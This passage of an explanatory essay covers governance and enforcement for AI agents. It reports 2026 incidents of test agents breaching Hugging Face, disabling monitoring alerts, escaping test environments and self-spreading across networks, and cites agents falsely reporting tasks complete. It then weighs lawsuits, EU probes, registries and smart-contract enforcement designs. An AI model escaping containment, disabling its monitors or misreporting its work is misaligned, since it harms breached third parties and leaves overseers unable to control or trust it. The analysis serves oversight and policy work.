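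The breach is much weaker evidence of how often deployed agents attack, because the agents in the test lacked the instructions, safeguards and automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products. When OpenAI later tested models with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, their tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. It also found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. These are OpenAI's own figures, and it tested the safeguards already knowing what had happened in the breach.

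In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If an agent turns off the software that monitors it, the company may have no record of a violation to give a regulator.

### California's lawsuit

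Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, filed a *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in a San Francisco court. He alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

The suit relies on two older bodies of law that were not written for AI. The first, California's Unfair Competition Law, forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it developed and tested its models. The second, public nuisance, covers conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people, and the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

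Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and abate the alleged nuisance. The state also seeks civil penalties, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, and the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No court has ruled on any of the claims yet.

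The penalty is $2,500 per defendant per violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both named defendants, the total would be $400,000, which would hardly deter a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be far larger if the court instead counted, for instance, the number of people a misleading statement reached. Even so, an order to test models differently would probably matter more than the penalties.

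According to the state, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents when the suit was filed. Losing control does not necessarily mean that an attack succeeded. OpenAI may also have used a broader definition for the investigators than for the public, so the gap does not prove that it concealed anything serious.

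In one alleged incident on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent escaped its test environment during a training run and used an outside chatbot. The state says that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in. If this is accurate, OpenAI had the information it needed but lacked a mechanism to act on it. Faster reporting to a regulator would not have helped, because the regulator would have had to call OpenAI and ask it to stop the run. A rule that such runs must halt on detection could have helped. In this case, a central body would do better to require automated enforcement than to attempt enforcement itself.

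OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that Anthropic and Meta also found their AI systems had hacked into places they should not have. This supports OpenAI's complaint that it was singled out, but it does not rebut the allegation that OpenAI tested its models carelessly.

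### Brussels and the research exemption

Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each briefed them on the incidents before going public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests, after a testing partner mistakenly gave the models real internet access.

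The first binding requests to companies, which Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates to 29 August, covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models on the market. The November questions were about the incidents, including how many there had been and which had occurred in Europe. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

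On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision might be delayed until January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Any formal case will face a dispute over whether the AI Act applies. The Act exempts research and testing on a model before its release, and some lawyers think this puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they begin to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face.

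Bloomberg's sources suggested another argument, that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 of the Act sets a duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from developing the models.

These arguments differ on when the Commission can act. On the official's reading, it has no case until an agent escapes and does something that affects Europe. If the duty to assess risks covers internal research, the Commission could ask, before any agent escapes, how a company contains its agents. The exemption may also apply differently to the two models involved in the July breach. It fits the research prototype well, because OpenAI never intended to release that model. But if GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market, it is much harder to describe the test as research before release.

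### What investigators can find out

In November, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for these investigations, said that the Commission received incident reports but lacked an overall picture. She said it had learned of some incidents from the press, and that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

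When a regulator relies on a company to report on itself, the company may leave out what embarrasses it. Virkkunen's last remark suggests a further problem, that even an honest company can report only what it has noticed. On 17 July, for example, OpenAI was still asking Hugging Face about the breach as a worried customer.

Defenders of central enforcement can reasonably reply that the alternatives would have found out even less. Hugging Face could investigate the attack on its own systems, but it could not count the incidents inside OpenAI. Outside researchers found some of them, though fewer than the company admitted to the state. OpenAI's monitoring software recorded a good deal, but OpenAI kept the records. The figure of more than 80 incidents became public because a state investigated and then sued. If the state's account is right, its inquiry revealed about three times as many incidents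 as voluntary disclosure had.

By May 2026, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about a powerful model called Mythos without obtaining access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Since August, it has had the legal power to demand access, and it can fine a company for misleading answers. An authority can also require companies to monitor their agents and keep records, so that they have information to disclose. Rivals and software cannot impose that duty on an unwilling company.

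Compelled disclosure still depends on how fully the company complies. California accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI says it has cooperated, and although a court can settle the dispute, it can't do so quickly.

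The lawsuit may also discourage companies from disclosing incidents voluntarily, because the state drew on incidents that OpenAI had disclosed that way. A company that publishes nothing gives investigators much less to start from, so voluntary disclosure can put more open companies at a disadvantage. This is an argument for compulsory reporting, with penalties for silence that outweigh the harm a company would suffer from an embarrassing report. California's current law falls short because it doesn't require a company to report an incident like the July breach.

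### Borders

An AI agent can act across borders within seconds, but an investigator needs a legal basis to follow it into another country. California alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and the most developed rules for its models are in the EU, so each government can act on only part of the problem.

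Governments can regulate foreign companies by setting conditions on access to their markets. Virkkunen said in October that several Chinese companies had received binding requests, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The EU has little leverage over a company that does not want to sell there, even if the company's agents can reach European systems. Pressure from other governments may also make an authority hesitate. Bloomberg noted that formal EU investigations could worsen relations with the United States, where President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

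Authorities can pool their efforts. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 American states that demanded answers about the July breach. But a joint demand does not give any state the power to inspect a company's systems in another country.

### Agents with nobody behind them

Every power discussed so far requires a company to question, and a decentralised agent may have none behind it. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Sovereign Agents*, add that such an agent can run on hardware that hides its activity even from the machine's owner. On a platform called Spore.fun, agents can create further agents, and the person who launches an agent can't shut it down alone. Designers, hardware owners and network maintainers then each bear only a small part of the responsibility.

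In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson call an AI agent "untethered" if there is no practical way to trace its actions to a legally accountable person or institution. This can happen by accident, for example when the agent's creator dies. They ask whether such agents should have to hold capital, so that they would lose money if they behaved badly, much as banks must hold capital to absorb their own losses. The idea responds to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who asked, as paraphrased in Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026), what anyone could do to an entity with no money to lose and no body to imprison.

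Since nobody can give orders to an untethered agent, companies that sell computing power or process payments would be liable if they served one that had not registered and put up capital. Cowen and Pearson borrow a comparison from Shruti Rajagopalan of the Mercatus Center, who likens an unregistered agent to a ship without a flag. Nobody forces the ship to register, but ports may turn it away.

The capital also limits how much misconduct the scheme can deter. An agent with no other assets can't lose more than it has put up. If an agent has put up 1,000 and has a 10% chance of getting caught, the threat of losing everything deters only breaches that gain 100 or less. A higher capital requirement would deter more but also keep out small and harmless agents.

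The economist James Broughel points to a more basic difficulty, which Cowen and Pearson largely concede. An agent can avoid the companies that would check its registration by running on private hardware, using stolen credentials or holding cryptocurrency. The agents that register and bear the costs of compliance are then mostly those that would have behaved fairly well anyway.

Broughel does not think this defeats the proposal. Banks have to check their customers' identities, and criminals still open accounts with false papers or through shell companies, yet nobody concludes that banks should stop checking. He judges a rule by whether it improves behaviour at the margin. That seems right for agents that need ordinary banks and cloud providers, which may be most of them, but it is less reassuring about the agents that can do the most damage. The agents that broke into Hugging Face got what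 they wanted without buying anything from it, and an agent with those abilities could probably also steal computing power.

### Halting many agents at once

Suppose an update to a popular AI model causes thousands of firms' marketing agents to start inventing laboratory certificates. Each firm can stop its own agent, and each platform can suspend the agents it hosts. The developer can withdraw the update, provided that the firms use the model through its servers rather than a downloaded copy. The AI Office can ask the developer to restrict the model, but it must first gather evidence and follow a procedure. Nobody can stop all the agents at once while someone finds out what went wrong.

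Reid and colleagues point to failures between agents that no single organisation's controls can reach, and to gaps in coordination that voluntary coalitions can't close either. One such gap is the lack of a way to coordinate a halt across operators. Stock markets have a partial solution. If the S&P 500 index falls by 7% from the previous day's close, trading pauses on every American exchange for 15 minutes, under rules that the exchanges and their regulator agreed in advance. The rule works because there is one number to watch, a known list of exchanges and a regulator with authority over all of them.

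AI agents have no equivalent of any of the three. No forum decides what should trigger a halt, who may order it, how long it lasts or who may restart the agents. After the July breach, major AI companies signed a non-binding agreement, organised by the White House, to develop AI responsibly. No complete list of operators exists, and such a list would omit agents that refuse to register.

Operators have little legal protection if they organise a halt themselves. A firm that stops its agents may break contracts with customers who depend on them. Competitors that agree to shut out the same agent risk antitrust liability, which the New York Stock Exchange faced in the *Silver* case. If the alarm proves false, someone must pay for the interrupted work. Without a statute that protects operators who act in good faith, each has a reason to wait for another to go first.

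An authority with the legal power to halt AI agents would still need someone to find every running copy. OpenAI began stopping the relevant tests on 20 July. By 23 July, its staff had reported that all work with that family of research models was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running. OpenAI was searching only its own systems, and its leadership backed the effort. An authority that ordered thousands of operators to stop would depend on each of them to find its own copies.

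## How the main institutional designs compare

An authority can order agents to halt only if it can find their operators. Three recent designs address this problem by giving every agent a registered identity and attaching rules to it. They are more ambitious than a platform that acts on peer reports or a governance graph because they also cover contracts between agents, disputes and compensation, but they have been tested much less.

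### AULA: a check before each act

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) is a registry scheme by Blycha and colleagues, who borrowed an idea for peer sanctions from the BaMbuti. A firm registers its agent, which links the agent to a legal person responsible for it. The firm also signs a mandate setting out what the agent may do, and can sign further contracts with the organisations the agent deals with. These documents, called smart legal instruments, combine ordinary legal language with clauses that software can test.

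Suppose the water-filter firm's mandate limits advertising spending to 500 a day, and its contract with the platform requires a certificate for any certification claim. Before each purchase or post, software attached to the agent, called the legal interlock, checks the action against both documents. It then allows the action, denies it, escalates it to a named person, or forwards it to the server that holds the agent's current legal status. It records the decision and the version of the clause it applied.

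A testable clause doesn't have to capture the full meaning of the legal language beside it. In one of Blycha and colleagues' examples, a contract obliges an agent to act "as a good agent", and the paired clause requires it to call home five times every 24 hours to ask how many cinema tickets to buy, and to buy none if nobody answers. An agent could obey that clause and still breach the broader duty. The parties can name a person or a language model to judge whether an action meets that duty before the agent takes it, or leave the question to a court afterwards.

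If the agent loses its authority, its credentials and those of any sub-agents it created stop working. Other participants' software then rejects them. The contract can require notice and time to fix the problem before this happens.

Blycha and colleagues write that AULA would prevent some failures, such as an agent having no identifiable owner, "by construction" among registered agents. They acknowledge that these are design claims and still need a formal specification. In November 2026, a simulation comparing AULA with existing controls was still running and had not yet produced results.

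The closest cited evidence comes from Flinders University, where researchers put a layer of fixed rules between users and four language models that advised on government matters. Every model improved across about 12,600 scored answers. But the researchers tested single answers to single questions and excluded agents from their recommendations.

AULA covers only registered agents. Participants can refuse to deal with unregistered agents, but those agents can still do some kinds of harm without anyone's cooperation. In a simplified test by Anthropic that made breaking into each machine trivial, an openly available model spread to every computer on an eight-node network in four of five trials.

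### ETHOS: penalties by smart contract

*Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024) proposes ETHOS, a global register that would enforce its rules through smart contracts. A smart contract is a program that can hold money and is stored on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. When someone sends the contract a request, the computers run the same code on the same data and agree on the result before they record it.

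For example, the filter firm could deposit 1,000 with a smart contract. The contract could return the money after a year without a breach, or pay it to customers if the ledger recorded a false claim. No clerk has to approve the payment, and nobody can change the code afterwards unless its author built in a way to do so. In AULA, by contrast, software evaluates the instruments and a separate component applies the result.

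A smart contract can use only the data on its ledger, so it depends on data feeds, known as oracles, for facts about the outside world. ETHOS would use several oracles and pay validators to check them. Validators would put down a deposit and lose it if they approved false data. This discourages lying, but validators who all consult the same outdated register will approve the same wrong answer.

ETHOS would sort agents into four tiers of risk and ban those in the highest, which includes agents for mass surveillance. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) would set the standards. Its members would vote, and smart contracts could carry out their decisions. The DAO could give medical experts more weight in votes on medical agents. An agent that met the standards would receive a non-transferable certificate. After a breach, a smart contract could revoke the certificate, or fine or freeze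 the agent.

If someone disputed a penalty, verifiers chosen for their reputation would examine the agent's recorded inputs and outputs, and a smart contract would carry out the result. This permanent record wouldn't remove all disputes over the facts, though Chaffer and colleagues expect it to. Even if it proved that the laboratory's register showed no certificate on Friday, the laboratory might still have issued one.

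ETHOS has had no empirical validation and some of its parts may be incompatible, according to the paper that proposes it. The paper suggests pilot programmes in particular industries, such as finance.

### Agents that write rules and humans who judge

Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, attributes many failures to having the same agent plan a job, carry it out and judge the result. In a two-week trial that Ruan cites, agents reported tasks as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise.

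The remedy is modelled on the separation of legislature, executive and courts. For each job, a group of AI agents negotiates a plan and writes it into smart contracts, including the permitted tools, resource limits and penalties. Worker agents and simpler software, not the agents that wrote the plan, then carry it out. Humans oversee the judging, and can inspect the records and use an emergency stop that overrides whatever the agents agreed. Disputes can go to the Judicial DAO.

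For the water-filter firm, the planning agents might require a certificate number for every certification claim. A worker agent would write the post, and separate software would check it before release.

This separation is incomplete. Agents put down deposits, and software can take the money as soon as it detects a breach, possibly well before a human reviews the case. Agents in different branches may also make the same mistakes. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, warns that nominally independent agents may share a model, training data and systematic errors.

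Ruan illustrates the design with a hypothetical cross-border financial settlement, which doesn't test it. Ruan also cites many experiments in which agents deceived people, leaked data or talked to each other for days. These support the diagnosis but don't show that the proposed architecture would help. Ruan also has an interest in the answer, as a member of the NetX Foundation, which is developing the system and its token.

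### Six designs side by side

The table shows who or what does each enforcement job in each design. It describes the governance graph and the platform with peer reports as their designers tested them, without anything a real operator might add.

| Design | Writes the rules | Detects | Decides | Sanctions | Hears appeals | Cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public regulator | Legislature | Complainants, companies' own reports, investigators | Regulator | Regulator | Courts | Agents with no identifiable company; firms beyond its jurisdiction |
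| Platform with peer reports and a verifier | Platform | Rival agents | AI verifier | Platform | Nobody | Agents elsewhere, or back under a new name |
| Governance graph | People who write the published file | Software | Software | Software | Nobody | Agents outside the system; breaches no detector covers |
| AULA | Legislatures and the parties to each contract | Software attached to each agent | The same software, with some cases sent to a person | Software and counterparties, which refuse to deal | The dispute process in the contract, then courts | Unregistered agents that need nothing from registered ones |
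| ETHOS | Members of a DAO | Data feeds and validators | Smart contracts, with some cases sent to people | Smart contracts | Verifiers chosen for their reputation | Agents that never register |
| Separation of powers | AI agents, within a charter | Monitoring software | Verification software and human overseers | Smart contracts | The Judicial DAO | Agents outside the network |

Only the public regulator has a long record in practice, and hardly any of that record concerns AI agents. Researchers have tested the second and third designs in simulations. Nobody has yet published results showing that the last three reduce harm.

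### Who would issue agent IDs

Registration could also help the simpler designs, because without it a platform can't keep out a banned agent that returns under a new name. Törnberg similarly argues that sanctions are harder to enforce when agents can be copied or replaced. He concludes that accountability has to rest on an identifiable operator, supported by records of what the agent did.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe an ID system designed at a workshop that the Center for AI Safety held with Gillian Hadfield. An agent would register with a third-party registry, which would know the legal person behind it and issue a pseudonymous identifier. Like a car's number plate, the identifier would reveal little to strangers, but someone the agent harmed could ask the registry to trace it to that legal person. The registry could also hold a profile listing the agent's model, test results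 and authority to act.

Other parties would decide how much to check. A website might ignore the ID, while a bank might demand proof of authority before a large transfer. The system would also have to track when agents are copied or merged, and handle agents that last anywhere from 20 milliseconds to 20 years.

Hadfield and colleagues think agent IDs could start with existing technical standards, without a new law or government body. That would be quick, but agents could avoid anyone who asks for an ID. Blycha and colleagues want governments to require agents to register before they can take part in the economy. A government could run the registry or accredit an independent one, but AI companies should not own it, because they would control the infrastructure that governs them.

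The EU already requires providers of many high-risk AI systems to register them in a public database, though registration doesn't control what the systems do. In November 2026, Singapore was exploring whether to adapt the internet's domain name system to track agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* (2026) calls for standard IDs and registries for agents, along with automated ways to contain them.

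The identifiers in Hadfield and colleagues' proposal are "pairwise", which normally means that each counterparty sees a different one. This protects privacy, since two platforms can't combine their records of an agent. But neither platform can tell that the other has banned the agent unless the registry links the identifiers. If it does, a ban follows the agent everywhere, whether the ban was justified or mistaken.

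### An honest agent is suspended

Even accurate software can suspend many agents by mistake. Suppose 100 of a platform's 10,000 agents break the rules. If the software suspends all 100, but also 1% of the honest agents, then 99 of its 199 suspensions, almost half, are mistakes.

Suppose the water-filter firm is one of the 99. Its laboratory issued a genuine certificate on Friday but won't enter it in the register until Wednesday. The agent advertises the certificate on Friday evening, the software finds no match, and the platform suspends the agent. The firm loses 400 a day, or 2,000 by Wednesday.

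The firm is most likely to spot the mistake, since its rivals have no reason to complain and nothing prompts the software to check again. A notice that names the rule and the missing record makes the mistake easy to find. AULA also compares the records of both sides to a transaction, but this misses errors the two sides share, such as when both relied on the same outdated register.

A public regulator would probably avoid this mistake, because it hears the firm before it decides. But it would take far longer than five days to stop a firm that was lying.

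The platform's staff could lift the suspension within hours if someone telephoned the laboratory. An appeal to the same verifier would get the same answer, because it would check the same register. Törnberg recommends independent appeals for this reason, and notes that appeals can reproduce the original bias if they aren't truly independent. The simulated version of this design has no appeals, so the firm would remain excluded.

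Under the governance graph, an agent wrongly flagged for the first time receives only a warning, and even a suspension ends automatically. The firm then gets its agent back, but no one has cleared the agent and the offence stays in the log.

AULA could do better still with a well-drafted contract. The software could deny the one disputed post and let the agent publish others while a named person checked the certificate. If the contract gave the firm five days to resolve the problem before it lost its authority, the agent would never be suspended. However, a dominant platform could insist on a contract with no notice period. AULA's designers list a procedure for reinstating agents but leave its specification to a later paper.

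In ETHOS, the verifiers would have to accept evidence from outside the ledger, such as a letter from the laboratory. In Ruan's design, a human overseer could stop the process, but that doesn't return a deposit. If a smart contract has already paid the deposit to customers, it can't take the money back, so the refund has to come from another source.

The firm bears the loss in all of these cases unless a contract or court ruling provides otherwise. Suing to recover 2,000 would rarely be worth the cost. AULA allows the parties to agree on compensation in advance, for instance 400 per day of a mistaken suspension. ETHOS requires riskier agents to carry insurance, but mainly for damage the agents cause to others. An enforcer that pays nothing for its mistakes has little financial reason to reduce them.

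### Robodebt: winning an appeal without stopping the error

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed people had not been entitled to. The scheme used simple arithmetic, not AI. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a total for the year. The scheme divided that total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

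Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their earnings for the year were A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. They correctly reported no income while on benefits, but the scheme counted A$1,000 of income in each of those fortnights and demanded money back. People then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old.

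The government claimed about A$1.76 billion in invalid debts from roughly 433,000 people, and collected about A$750 million of it. Some of these people appealed and won. From early 2017, members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The government neither appealed these rulings nor applied them to anyone else, so each ruling corrected one debt while the scheme continued to produce more.

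In November 2019, after Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court, the government conceded that the debt was unlawful and stopped relying on averaging alone. It announced refunds in 2020. Taxpayers funded the refunds, a class action settlement of A$112 million and a further A$475 million that the government agreed to pay in 2025. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, reported in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal".

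An appeal body for AI agents would need the power to correct the rule as well as the individual case. If it finds that the water-filter agent was suspended because the laboratory's register was out of date, the platform should look for every other agent suspended for the same reason. AULA and the governance graph would make that search easy because both record which version of a rule led to each decision. But someone must still order the search, and the body that made the mistake may not want to.

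### The DAO: a reversal that nobody had planned

The attack on The DAO, a blockchain investment fund, forced Ethereum's users to decide whether to accept the result of faulty code. The fund let investors withdraw their share, but its program sent the money before it finished updating the investor's balance. The attacker used a program that requested another withdrawal as soon as it received a payment. Because the balance still appeared full, The DAO paid repeatedly.

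The fund's own rules then held the diverted money for several weeks, which gave people time to argue. Some wanted to return it to the investors. Others thought a blockchain would lose its purpose if its users could undo a transaction that the code had allowed. The victims had no appeal body to turn to.

Ethereum's developers wrote new software that moved the money to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. The people who ran the network's computers then had to decide whether to install it. In an informal vote weighted by ether holdings, 87% supported the change, but the voters held only about 5.5% of all ether. Most of the network switched on 20 July 2016. The old ledger, on which the withdrawal still stands, is now a separate currency called Ethereum Classic.

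The DAO's investors got their money back in about five weeks, far faster than most of Robodebt's victims. But The DAO held around 14% of all ether, so people across the network had a reason to care. A filter firm that lost a deposit of 1,000 to a faulty data feed could not expect thousands of strangers to rewrite the ledger for it, so it would need an appeal procedure that existed before the mistake.

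### Who settles a dispute

Most of the designs in the table split enforcement among several parties. Even the public regulator answers to courts and applies rules that a legislature wrote. The governance graph comes closest to a single enforcer, since one operator's software detects, decides and sanctions, but people still write its rules.

The designs differ most in who decides when a firm disputes the result. Depending on the design, this may be a judge, a dispute process the firm agreed to in a contract, or verifiers with a good reputation on a blockchain. The simulated platform and the governance graph have nobody to decide disputes, although a real operator could add an appeal to either without changing how the software detects breaches. For the honest filter firm, being able to appeal would matter more than whether a platform, a contract or a blockchain had suspended its agent.
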